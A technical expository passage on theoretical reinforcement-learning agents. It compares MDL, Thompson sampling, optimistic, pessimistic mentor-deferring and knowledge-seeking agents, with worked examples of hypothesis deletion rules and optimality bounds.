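With stochastic classes, static MDL's total error can be of the same order, but it does less harm. Poland and Hutter take a fair coin as the true source and add N coins whose biases approach 1/2. With equal weights, the total squared error is at least (N − 4)/84, so it again grows in proportion to 1/w. But the error falls roughly as 1/n over a very long period, because the wrong coins that the method chooses are nearly fair. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice. In the deterministic example, the error stays large until the last wrong hypothesis fails.

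A learner that follows only one hypothesis at a time faces another danger when its class contains both deterministic and stochastic hypotheses. Suppose the class contains "always 0" and a fair coin, with equal weights, and the true source is the coin. If the first flip is a 0, "always 0" has twice the coin's posterior weight, and static MDL assigns zero probability to a 1 on the next flip. Its expected logarithmic loss is therefore infinite. The mixture assigns that outcome a probability of 1/6, so its loss is finite.

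Poland and Hutter point out that static MDL is nevertheless used throughout machine learning. Training a neural network with a penalty for complexity and then using only that network roughly amounts to searching for the best two-part code. The practical reason, according to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, is that the Bayes mixture is often impossible to compute and computationally demanding even to approximate.

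### An agent that trusts the first survivor

An agent's choice of hypothesis affects what it observes next, whereas a predictor receives the same data whichever hypothesis it follows. Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that uses exact matching to choose one hypothesis at a time. It has a list of deterministic environments and uses the first one consistent with its history as its model. It acts optimally for that model most of the time, but at each step n it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n and chooses its actions at random for the next log n steps. On average, the first million steps include about 14 bursts, which take up roughly 100 steps in total.

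They prove that with geometric discounting this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof starts from the facts that a contradicted environment stays contradicted and that the history never contradicts the true environment. The agent therefore only moves down its list, never past the true environment, and must eventually settle on some model ν.

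Suppose the model ν, which may be false, gave recommendations seriously worse than the best ones for a lasting share of the time. Bursts would then begin at such moments infinitely often, because the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum over those steps. Under geometric discounting, only the next h steps matter appreciably, for some fixed h. If the agent took the truly best actions for those steps, it would see something that contradicted ν. With two actions, a random burst does this with probability 2^(−h−1). This chance is small but the same in every sufficiently long burst, so with probability 1 one of them succeeds. The agent would then drop ν, contrary to the assumption that it had settled on it.

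The argument gives no useful guarantee about speed. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 22 steps carry about 90% of the total weight. A burst then follows one particular course of action with probability 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8 million. Only about ln n bursts occur in n steps, so if just one course of action exposes the error, the agent may need around e^8,000,000 steps to find the error.

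### How far ahead the agent looks

The theorem depends on the discount function. Suppose that a reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight then lies beyond step 2t, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discount function no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal. To find out whether forgoing reward now leads to more later, an agent at step t may have to forgo it for another t steps. An agent that does this infinitely often spends too much of its time exploring, but one that eventually stops can miss a better reward forever.

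The discount function also sets the length of the run of "down" in the proof that strong optimality is impossible. The run must cover more than a quarter of the remaining discounted weight, which takes three steps with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that begins such a run gets a value of at most 0.36, compared with 0.5 for staying with "up". If the third "down" in a row instead unlocks a reward of 1 from then on, always choosing "down" is worth 0.81, but an agent that has given up such runs never discovers that reward.

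Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, since a program can simulate any such policy and reward the opposite action. Their own agent is not computable either, because no program can list all the computable environments and no others. But a program with access to random numbers can run the agent if the class is restricted, for example, to finite-state environments with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

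### What noise does to the agent

Suppose a faulty sensor flips 5% of the agent's one-bit observations. The first flipped bit makes the history contradict the true environment, so one of the two facts behind the proof no longer holds. Any deterministic hypothesis has at least a 5% chance of being wrong at each step. The agent therefore changes its model at least once every 20 steps on average and never settles on one.

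This can do harm because nothing ensures that each new model leads to good actions. Suppose "up" always gives 0.4, while "down" gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Let the agent's hypotheses be finite tables of past rewards for "down", each followed by the assumption that "down" gives 1 from then on, with shorter tables first. After any history, the first hypothesis that matches it is a table of rewards already seen, so it predicts 1 for the next "down". When "down" gives 0 instead, the agent moves to a longer table that again predicts 1. It therefore keeps choosing "down" and averages 0.25 per step instead of 0.4. If the hypotheses assumed zeros after the table instead, the agent would avoid "down" even if it gave 1 three quarters of the time. A list of all computable environments can lead to the same behaviour if it puts such tables early enough.

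With enough observations of "down", a two-part code over biased coins would select a hypothesis with an average reward near 0.25, which would make "up" the better choice. Lattimore and Hutter leave the extension to stochastic environments as an open problem. They believe it is possible but expect the analysis to be messy.

### Thompson sampling

An agent using *Thompson sampling* acts on one stochastic hypothesis at a time, chosen at random. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version for any countable class of stochastic environments. The agent draws an environment according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for it over one *effective horizon*, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of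 steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps. The agent lowers ε over time, so each plan covers a growing share of that weight.

In the six-state walk, the Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never left the first state, although there was a 50% chance of a good reward at the far end. Thompson sampling draws the environment with the good reward half of the time, and the agent then walks to the far end. The chance that it has not set off after ten draws is 1 in 1,024. Reaching the end reveals which environment the agent is in.

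Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in the class, which they call *asymptotic optimality in mean*. With probability 1, the true environment's weight stays above some positive number, and the mixture's predictions about the agent's own behaviour become accurate. The agent keeps drawing any hypothesis with substantial weight, so the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis is part of this behaviour. If the hypothesis made wrong predictions about this policy, the agent would observe the errors and the hypothesis would lose weight. The environments that the agent still draws are therefore nearly right about their own optimal policies. They are also nearly right about the truly best policy, because the agent sometimes draws the true environment as well. Each such environment assigns its own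 optimal policy at least as high a value as the truly best policy, so the true value of that policy must be close to the best.

Like weak optimality, optimality in mean allows infinitely many bad mistakes, but it limits their probability instead of the share of time they take up. Neither implies the other in general. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper leaves open whether it is.

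### When the sample includes the noise

The two ways of writing down a random environment are also not interchangeable under Thompson sampling, where the agent follows one hypothesis at a time. Suppose the agent already knows that the source is the 3/4 coin. Before each flip, it can take a sure reward of 0.5 or bet on a 0, for a reward of 1 if it wins. If the agent draws the stochastic hypothesis, the bet has an expected reward of 0.25, so it takes the sure reward every time.

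The coin can also be written as a family of deterministic programs, one for each infinite tape of random bits, from which the agent draws one. A tape fixes every future flip, so the best policy for that tape is to bet whenever it shows a 0, which is a quarter of the time. The real flips are independent of the tape, so the agent wins only a quarter of these bets. It averages (3/4 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.25), or about 0.44 per step. Drawing a new tape does not help, because even a tape that matches all past flips contains no information about future ones.

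(This example follows from the definitions and does not come from the literature.) An agent that averaged over the tapes would value the bet at 0.25 and decline it, as it would with the stochastic hypothesis. The theorem does not cover the version with tapes, because there are uncountably many tapes and each has a prior weight of zero. Leike and colleagues note that their proof divides by prior weights, so every hypothesis must have a positive weight.

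### Where Thompson sampling does badly

An action can be the best choice on average without being the best under any single hypothesis. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives slightly less than 1, say 0.99. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with a moderate discount factor always pulls the first arm. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because under every hypothesis some other arm is better. It tries about n/2 arms before it finds the right one. With n = 1,000, it loses about 500 units of reward in the first 1,000 steps, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10. But the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step, so after about 50,000 steps it has lost more than Thompson sampling.

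Thompson sampling is also not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, the agent can receive a reward of 1/2 at every step or take a two-step detour that gives no reward. For each k, the class includes a hypothesis under which the detour leads to a better reward from step k onwards. No history shorter than k can refute that hypothesis, so some of these hypotheses always remain possible and the agent draws one infinitely often. It then takes the first step of the detour. It would do better to turn back at that point, but it is committed to its policy and takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces its value by 0.045 each time, so its value doesn't converge to the optimal value.

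*Regret* is how much less total reward an agent gets than it would have by following the best policy from the start. Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the discount function is well behaved and the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that the loss from past mistakes fades once the agent switches to the best policy. With geometric discounting, recovery would have to become ever faster, which few environments allow. No agent has such a guarantee in environments with traps. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a large reward.

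### Exploring without commitment

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not cover random policies, which can explore infinitely often while the probability of exploring at any given step goes to zero. For example, suppose an agent chooses "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise chooses "up". After a million steps, this probability is 1%, so the agent loases almost nothing by exploring. The probability that it chooses "down" three times in a row is about 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity over separate groups of three steps, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many such runs. If the environment changes so that a run of three unlocks a better reward, the agent eventually finds it, however late the change comes.

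The agent must decide again at each step. If it instead committed to a full run with probability 1/t, it would complete runs about as often, but its value would fall by about 0.14 at the start of each run. It would then fail to be strongly optimal for the same reason Thompson sampling does.

Cohen and colleagues build their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, on this principle. When it is not exploring, Inq follows the best policy for the whole mixture, as AIXI does. It explores through *expeditions*, which are m-step plans that maximize the expected change in its posterior weights. At each step it considers expeditions of every length, including ones it could have started earlier. It takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a two-step expedition, the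 limit is 1/12 at each step, so Inq completes it with probability at most 1/144.

The proof of strong optimality relies on a prior with finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment is the true one. Inq's probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, which can happen only if even the most informative expeditions would yield almost no new information. The mixture's predictions must then be nearly correct for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including those Inq does not take, so following the best policy for the mixture is close to optimal.

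The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not become more far-sighted over time. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without this limit can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all of them, even if it makes random choices, but Inq is computable for some smaller classes of environments.

### The grid-world comparison

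Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Inq against Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added phases of exploration. The agents had to find a single dispenser on a square grid. The dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered its cell. Each result was an average over 50 simulations with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents planned only six steps ahead, using 600 samples of possible futures for each decision.

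On a 10-by-10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq again matched BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think the short planning horizon explains the difference. When Thompson sampling draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away, its planner finds no reward and the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp still have a reason to visit new cells. From a corner of an open grid, an agent can reach 28 cells within six moves, which is 28% of the smaller grid and 7% of the larger one.

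The experiment is therefore weak evidence against drawing one hypothesis at a time. In theory, Thompson sampling plans over its effective horizon, which is about 460 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01. An agent that could plan that far would walk straight to the cell where it supposed the dispenser was and learn something on arrival.

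## Optimistic agents: removal by contradiction and by likelihood ratio

Thompson sampling explores because it sometimes draws a hypothesis under which an unfamiliar action looks good. An optimistic agent always acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the highest reward. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes two versions of this agent. One has a finite class of deterministic environments and deletes each at its first wrong prediction. The other has a finite class of stochastic environments and deletes those whose likelihood falls too far below the best one's. Both versions are optimistic in the same way and assume the true environment is in the class, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the scoring rule.

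### Deleting contradicted environments

The deterministic agent considers every pair of a remaining environment and a policy, and picks the pair with the highest discounted reward. It follows that policy until an observation or reward contradicts the chosen environment, then picks again from the environments that still match the history.

In the six-state walk with a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never left the first state. The optimistic agent sets off at once because it acts as if the environment with the good ending is the true one. If the last state gives −1, this one observation rules out that environment, and the agent walks back and never makes the trip again.

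Sunehag and Hutter prove that after some finite step T the agent acts exactly optimally. The class is finite, so deletions eventually stop. The true environment is never deleted, because the history never contradicts it. Let ν* be the environment the agent is acting on once deletions have stopped. No later observation contradicts ν*, so the agent receives exactly the rewards that ν* predicts. The agent chose ν* because no remaining environment, including the true one, offered a higher value. Its reward is therefore at least as high as the best attainable in the true environment, and it cannot be higher.

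ν* may still be false. It can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, but this does no harm. A false hypothesis costs the optimist reward only if it predicts more than the agent gets, and the missing reward then contradicts it. This is why the optimist can do without the random bursts of exploration that Lattimore and Hutter gave their list-following agent.

The proof also requires ν* to remain the most optimistic choice while it matches the history. Suppose a better plan later existed in another remaining environment ν′. Both environments matched everything that happened in between, so the agent could have planned from the start to take the same actions and then switch to the better plan. Under ν′, that combined plan would have had a higher value than the one the agent chose, which is impossible because the agent chose the most optimistic plan. The argument relies on geometric discounting,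 which keeps the relative importance of two future rewards the same over time.

### At most 414 bad steps

The same reasoning limits how often the agent can be far from optimal. Here the value of a policy is the plain discounted sum of its rewards, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. Choose a tolerance ε, and let ℓ be the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε:

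γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) = ε, so ℓ = ln(ε(1 − γ)) / ln γ.

If ν* predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, the agent gets what ν* predicts for those steps and can lose at most ε afterwards. It can therefore be more than ε below the optimum only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction. With |M| environments in the class, there are at most |M| − 1 contradictions, since the true environment survives. Because −ln γ is at least 1 − γ, the number of such steps is at most

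(|M| − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

For 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 9 × 46.05, or about 414 steps. (The 2012 version of the theorem multiplies by |M| instead of |M| − 1, which gives 460.)

The bound does not limit when the bad steps occur. An environment that matches the true one for a million steps can still mislead the agent afterward. The bound is also linear in the size of the class, while the halving algorithm's is logarithmic. Sunehag and Hutter note that linear is the best possible in general. Hutter's example shows why, since only one of its N actions gives a reward and each failed action eliminates a single environment.

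As with the halving algorithm, one faulty sensor reading is enough to delete the true environment. Once the class is empty, the algorithm stops.

### Deleting by likelihood ratio

The second version of the agent uses threshold exclusion. After each step, it deletes every environment whose likelihood is less than a fraction z of the highest likelihood in the class. The deletion is permanent, unlike in the variant described in the first section.

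This agent also chooses its hypothesis again at every step. A stochastic environment can stop being the most optimistic without being close to deletion, for example if bad luck puts the agent in a situation where the environment predicts little reward.

If every environment is deterministic, the threshold rule removes exactly the environments that the history contradicts, whatever z is. So exact matching is a special case of this rule too, and the theorems differ only because an unlikely history can cause the rule to remove the true environment when it is stochastic.

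An agent can remove the true environment μ after an unlucky history. To see how likely this is, take a false environment ν and follow the ratio ν(h)/μ(h) as the history h grows. Each percept e occurs with probability μ(e) and multiplies the ratio by ν(e)/μ(e). The expected factor is the sum of μ(e) · ν(e)/μ(e) over the percepts possible under μ, which is at most 1 because the ν(e) sum to at most 1. The ratio starts at 1 and does not grow on average, whatever actions the agent takes.

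By Doob's martingale inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind has a probability of at most z of ever reaching 1/z. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, explain it in terms of betting. If the price of a share in a fair game multiplied by c more often than one time in c, a gambler could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that price, which is impossible in a fair game.

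The agent deletes the true environment only if this ratio reaches 1/z for at least one of the |M| − 1 false environments. Adding up their probabilities, the true environment survives the agent's entire infinite lifetime with probability at least

1 − z(|M| − 1).

With 10 environments and z = 0.001, that is at least 0.991.

### What happens to the false environments

The rest of the proof uses a result about *merging of opinions*. With probability 1, for each false environment ν, either the ratio ν(h)/μ(h) goes to 0, or the probabilities that ν gives to all future events converge to the true ones, provided the agent keeps following its own policy. In the first case, the agent eventually deletes ν. In the second, ν becomes harmless, because the value it predicts for the agent's policy converges to the true value. For instance, with γ = 0.9, if two environments' probabilities for future events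 never differ by more than 0.01, the values they give the policy are within 0.1 of each other.

After finitely many deletions, every remaining environment is therefore nearly right about the results of the agent's policy. If the true environment is still in the class, the most optimistic prediction is at least as high as the best value truly attainable, and the agent gets nearly what that prediction says. (The agent may act on different environments at different steps. Sunehag and Hutter deal with this by building an artificial environment that, after each history, makes the predictions of whichever one the agent is using there.)

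With probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), for every tolerance ε, the agent eventually stays within ε of the optimum, though it may never become exactly optimal. The deterministic agent is certain to become exactly optimal, and there is a limit on how many bad steps it takes. The 2012 paper leaves a similar limit for stochastic classes to future work.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes the agent less likely to remove the true environment, but it also keeps false ones for longer. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and a false hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 3/4. Each 1 multiplies the likelihood ratio of the false hypothesis to the fair coin by 1.5, and each 0 multiplies it by 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.144 per flip on average, so the ratio takes about ln(1,000)/0.144, or 48 flips, to fall below 0.001. The table also covers a false hypothesis that is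 harder to distinguish from a fair coin.

| z | Truth survives among 10 environments | Flips to reject a 0.75 coin | Flips to reject a 0.55 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 0.1 | 16 | 458 |
| 0.01 | at least 0.91 | 32 | 916 |
| 0.001 | at least 0.991 | 48 | 1,375 |
| 0.0001 | at least 0.9991 | 64 | 1,833 |

Exact matching would delete "always 1" at the first 0, after two flips on average, but it could never delete either of these coins.

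Deleting the true hypothesis can lose much more reward than keeping a false one too long. Suppose the agent can choose "up" for a sure reward of 0.6 or "down" for a coin flip that gives a reward of 1 or 0. It knows that the probability of getting 1 is either 1/2 or 3/4. If the true probability is 1/2, the optimist chooses "down" until it deletes the 3/4 hypothesis. With z = 0.001, it loses an average of 0.1 per step for about 48 steps, or 4.8 in total. If the true probability is 3/4 and the agent wrongly deletes that hypothesis, it chooses "up" from then on and loses an average of 0.15 per step forever. Making z ten times smaller adds about 1.6 to the temporary loss and makes the upper bound on the probability of the permanent loss ten times smaller, which seems a good trade for an agent with a long future.

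A Bayesian agent that starts with equal weights and maximizes only the next expected reward runs a much larger risk. If the true probability is 3/4, the first flip still has a 1/4 chance of giving no reward. The weight of the 3/4 hypothesis then falls to 1/3, and the expected reward from "down" falls to about 0.58, so the agent switches to "up" and never flips the coin again.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the class. With 1,001 environments, z = 0.001 gives no guarantee, because 1 − 1,000z is 0. Restoring the 0.991 guarantee requires lowering z to 0.000009, and rejecting the 3/4 coin then takes about 81 flips instead of 48. A larger class therefore adds little to the time needed to reject any one environment, though the agent has more environments to reject.

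### When deletion does no good

In the coin game, an optimist that never deleted a candidate would choose "down" forever, even if the coin were fair. But Sunehag and Hutter also study an agent that should keep all its candidates. Each candidate is itself a mixture that dominates the true environment, and the agent acts on the most optimistic one. The candidates might be Solomonoff-style mixtures for several universal machines, so someone who cannot decide whether to base the machine on C or Haskell can include both.

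A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that every distribution that dominates the truth also merges with it. Each candidate therefore eventually predicts the results of the agent's policy correctly, so there are no persistently misleading candidates for the agent to delete. The proof of optimality still requires that, from some step on, at least one candidate always predicts a best value as high as the true one. Deletion can never add such a candidate but can remove the only one, which is why Sunehag and Hutter remark that deletion would only worsen the guarantees.

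In the six-state walk, for instance, the two candidates could be a prior that gives 90% probability to the environment with the good ending and one that gives it 10%. Both dominate the true environment, whichever it is. Under the first prior, walking is worth about 0.22, so the agent starts walking. When it reaches the last state, both priors update to certainty about the true environment. Deleting the first prior before the walk would have left the agent in the first state forever.

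### Deleting shared laws

A bound that is linear in the number of environments is of little use when the class is large. Sunehag and Hutter improve the bound by building environments out of *laws*. A law predicts some features of the next observation and makes no prediction about the others. A set of laws defines an environment if, in every situation, the laws together predict every feature and no two contradict each other.

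Suppose a panel has 20 switches, and each switch either always gives a reward of 1 or never does. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible panels but only 40 laws, two for each switch. The law "switch 7 gives a reward" predicts the reward when the agent presses switch 7 and makes no prediction otherwise. A press that contradicts this law eliminates half of the remaining panels.

An observation that contradicts an environment contradicts at least one of its laws. If T is the set of laws and a complete environment needs at least l of them, there can be at most |T| − l contradictions, which is 20 for the panel. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit on bad steps falls from about 48 million to about 921.

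Describing environments by their laws leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, because the history contradicts an environment exactly when it contradicts one of that environment's laws. But it gives a tighter bound on how often the agent can be wrong. How well exact matching works for an optimistic agent therefore depends less on the number of hypotheses than on how much they have in common.

### Adding environments over time

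For an infinite list of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter have the agent start with a finite set and add the others one at a time. The designer chooses a budget that grows with time. The agent counts the steps at which its hypotheses have disagreed about the action it was about to take, and adds the next environment only if this count is below the budget. A second rule limits how many environments it may have added by then.

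If the budget grows more slowly than time, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. Sunehag and Hutter prove this for an agent that cares only about the next reward, and describe what changes for one that looks further ahead. With a budget of √t, the agent has considered at most about 1,000 environments after a million steps, so once the true environment is among them, errors take up at most about 0.1% of its time. But if the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, the agent cannot add it before step 1,000,000. With a faster-growing budget, the agent would add it sooner but could make more errors afterwards.

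They have no such result for stochastic environments. A newly added environment may disagree with the others for a long time before the agent can tell which is right, and nothing limits that time in advance.

### Testing predicted returns

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a limit on errors for finite classes of stochastic environments. Its agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), removes environments that predict the wrong amount of reward. Earlier algorithms for simpler settings counted how often one state followed another and compared the frequencies with each hypothesis. This method fails in a general environment, where the whole history can matter and no history occurs twice.

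MERL finds the policy and the two remaining environments for which the predicted values over the next d steps differ most. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps, then records how far the actual return fell short of the higher prediction and how far it exceeded the lower one. Otherwise, MERL follows the best policy for the first environment on its list. This policy must be nearly optimal because all the remaining environments give similar predicted values for every policy.

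The agent keeps a running total of these errors for each environment. For the true environment, the errors average 0, and the total after E tests is typically at most about √E. In every test, at least one of the two environments has an expected error above a fixed positive amount, and a total of such errors grows in proportion to E. MERL deletes an environment when its total exceeds √(2E ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small number that depends on how often the designer will accept a failure.

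With N environments and a failure probability of δ, the number of steps at which MERL is more than ε below the optimum is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²(N / (δε(1 − γ))).

Lattimore and colleagues also construct a class for which no algorithm can do better than N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ), up to a constant. Each environment in that class has a different action that yields reward slightly more often than the rest.

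For the deterministic optimist, the corresponding bound grows as N/(1 − γ), and only logarithmically as ε shrinks. The extra factor of 1/(ε(1 − γ))² in MERL's bound is due to noise in the worst case. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent has to detect a difference of 1% of the highest possible value, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples when outcomes are noisy. Halving ε adds about 62 steps to the deterministic bound of 414 but roughly quadruples MERL's. With all constants included, MERL's bound is more than 10¹⁵ bad steps for 10 environments and δ = 0.01. That figure reflects the loose constants in the proof and does not predict the agent's actual performance.

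The theorem extends to infinite classes if a finite number of environments approximate all the others to within ε. No algorithm has a finite bound for the class of all computable environments.

Sunehag and Hutter object to the way MERL explores. If one option has a return between 0 and 0.3 and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8, MERL investigates the first because there is more disagreement about it, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimistic agent would ignore the first option. Sunehag and Hutter propose an agent that deletes environments as MERL does but acts optimistically. They prove a similar bound for it when only the next reward matters, and conjecture that the bound also holds for agents that look further ahead.

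MERL's rule and the likelihood rule also delete different environments. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every reward correctly but treats an irrelevant light as a fair coin, while another correctly predicts the light's simple pattern. The first hypothesis's likelihood halves at every step relative to the second's, so with z = 0.001 the likelihood rule deletes it after 10 steps. MERL keeps it because its predicted returns are right. Sunehag and Hutter do not decide whether scoring observations or rewards is better. They say that scoring observations makes better use of the data, but they also cite Hutter's view that observations can be extremely complex and that rewards may be the better basis for choosing a model.

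### Deleting by posterior weight

BayesExp, the Bayesian agent with exploration phases that Cohen and colleagues tested on their grids, uses a different exclusion rule. According to Sunehag and Hutter, it compares an environment's likelihood with the weighted average of the others instead of with the highest likelihood, which amounts to deleting environments with low posterior weight. With 10 equally weighted environments, the average is between one tenth of the highest likelihood and the highest likelihood itself, so the two rules differ by at most a factor of 10.

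The posterior rule has an advantage in infinite classes. Under the likelihood rule, the chance of removing the true environment adds up over all the false ones, so this sum is not enough for an infinite class. Under the posterior rule, the true environment is compared only with the mixture ξ, so Doob's inequality applies directly to the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h). The posterior weight of the true environment therefore falls below a fraction z of its prior weight with probability at most z, however many hypotheses there are. In a finite class with equal weights, the posterior rule has no advantage, because the false environments also take longer to fall below the lower threshold.

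When its remaining environments are close together, BayesExp acts on their weighted average. Otherwise it explores, for example by choosing the policy it expects to learn most from. Sunehag and Hutter criticise this for the same reason they criticise MERL, and would have the agent act on the most optimistic environment instead.

### Pessimistic agents

Like other forms of asymptotic optimality, the guarantees for optimistic agents do not protect against traps. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one remaining environment, then choose optimistically among the rest. In Hutter's heaven and hell example, this would rule out both actions.

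Cohen and Hutter propose a pessimistic agent. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and selects them from the top until their total weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across the selected hypotheses is highest. The most pessimistic of these hypotheses may determine what the agent does even if its weight is small, just as the most optimistic one may for an optimistic agent.

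The agent repeats the selection at each step, so it deletes no hypothesis permanently. In the example from the first section, "always 1" and the coin start with 90% of the weight between them, so with β = 0.8 the agent leaves out "repeat 1101". After 110, "always 1" has failed and "repeat 1101" has 64% of the weight, so the agent selects it along with the coin. Permanent deletion would have removed "repeat 1101" before the observations supported it.

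A pessimist has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors. It hands over control if the mentor's value under those hypotheses exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to 0. As with the optimist, the proof relies on merging, in which all the hypotheses in the selected set eventually agree with the truth about the consequences of the agent's policy.

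Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the opening of a particular valve. If checking for E is simple enough, the class contains a twin of the true environment μ, identical except that all rewards are 0 forever once E happens. Until then, the twin predicts exactly what μ predicts. Neither exact matching nor probabilistic scoring can lower its weight relative to μ's, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value c. As long as the twin is in the selected set, any plan that begins by triggering E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses a different plan, or asks the mentor if every plan is that bad. Doob's inequality limits the chance that the weight of μ, and with it the twin's, ever falls too low for selection. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

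(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)).

With w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. If the mentor first acts alone until the weight of μ rises to 0.9, β = 0.999991 is enough. Cohen describes the drawbacks of such caution in a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*: a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human.

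### Pessimism without selecting hypotheses

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later agent that keeps its whole mixture of hypotheses instead of a selected set, and follows the best policy for that mixture, as AIXI does. The agent is cautious because its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. When its expected value falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor.

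If the mixture gives probability p to a reward of −L forever, the expected value is at most

(1 − p) − Lp = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough for the agent to hand over control. A universal mixture always contains hypotheses under which disaster follows some event that has not yet happened, and the simpler the event, the more weight they have. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for the complexity of an event, the agent never causes it before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. Unlike the 2020 bound, this condition does not depend on the prior weight of the true environment.

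That weight does affect how often the agent needs help. The expected number of steps at which it hands over control for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)), or about 69,000 for L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 1/1,024. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random to learn from what the mentor does. It starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the periods slowly get longer. With γ = 0.9, they still take up about a fifth of its time after a million steps and about 3% after a billion.

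The agent treats all novelty as dangerous, even novelty that would be welcome. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may never achieve a good result that requires more skill than any mentor has.

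## Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

Pessimistic agents treat novelty as a danger, but a *knowledge-seeking agent* looks for it, because it receives no outside reward and chooses the actions it expects to learn most from. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes the first such agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, since it chooses actions as AIXI does but doesn't need rewards. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he says that for this agent "exploration is exploitation", so it never has to weigh exploring against collecting reward.

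A knowledge-seeking agent needs a measure of how much it has learned, but the measures Orseau first chose work only for deterministic hypotheses. As Orseau acknowledges in the interview, an agent with stochastic hypotheses can update its weights perfectly and still watch a detuned television forever.

### Three measures of learning

Knowledge-seeking agents keep a mixture ξ and update it by Bayes' rule. According to Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), they differ from a Bayes-optimal reward seeker only in their *utility function*, which replaces the reward. Let ξ(e) be the probability that the mixture gave to the percept e before it occurred. The three utilities are:

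| Agent | Utility of percept e |
|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) |
| Information-seeking | H(w) − H(w given e) |

H(w) is the *entropy* of the hypotheses' weights, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν). It is 0 bits when one hypothesis has all the weight and 10 bits when 1,024 hypotheses share it equally. The information-seeking agent therefore gains utility when its uncertainty about the hypotheses falls. Orseau proposed the Square and Shannon agents in 2011, and Orseau et al. proposed the information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013).

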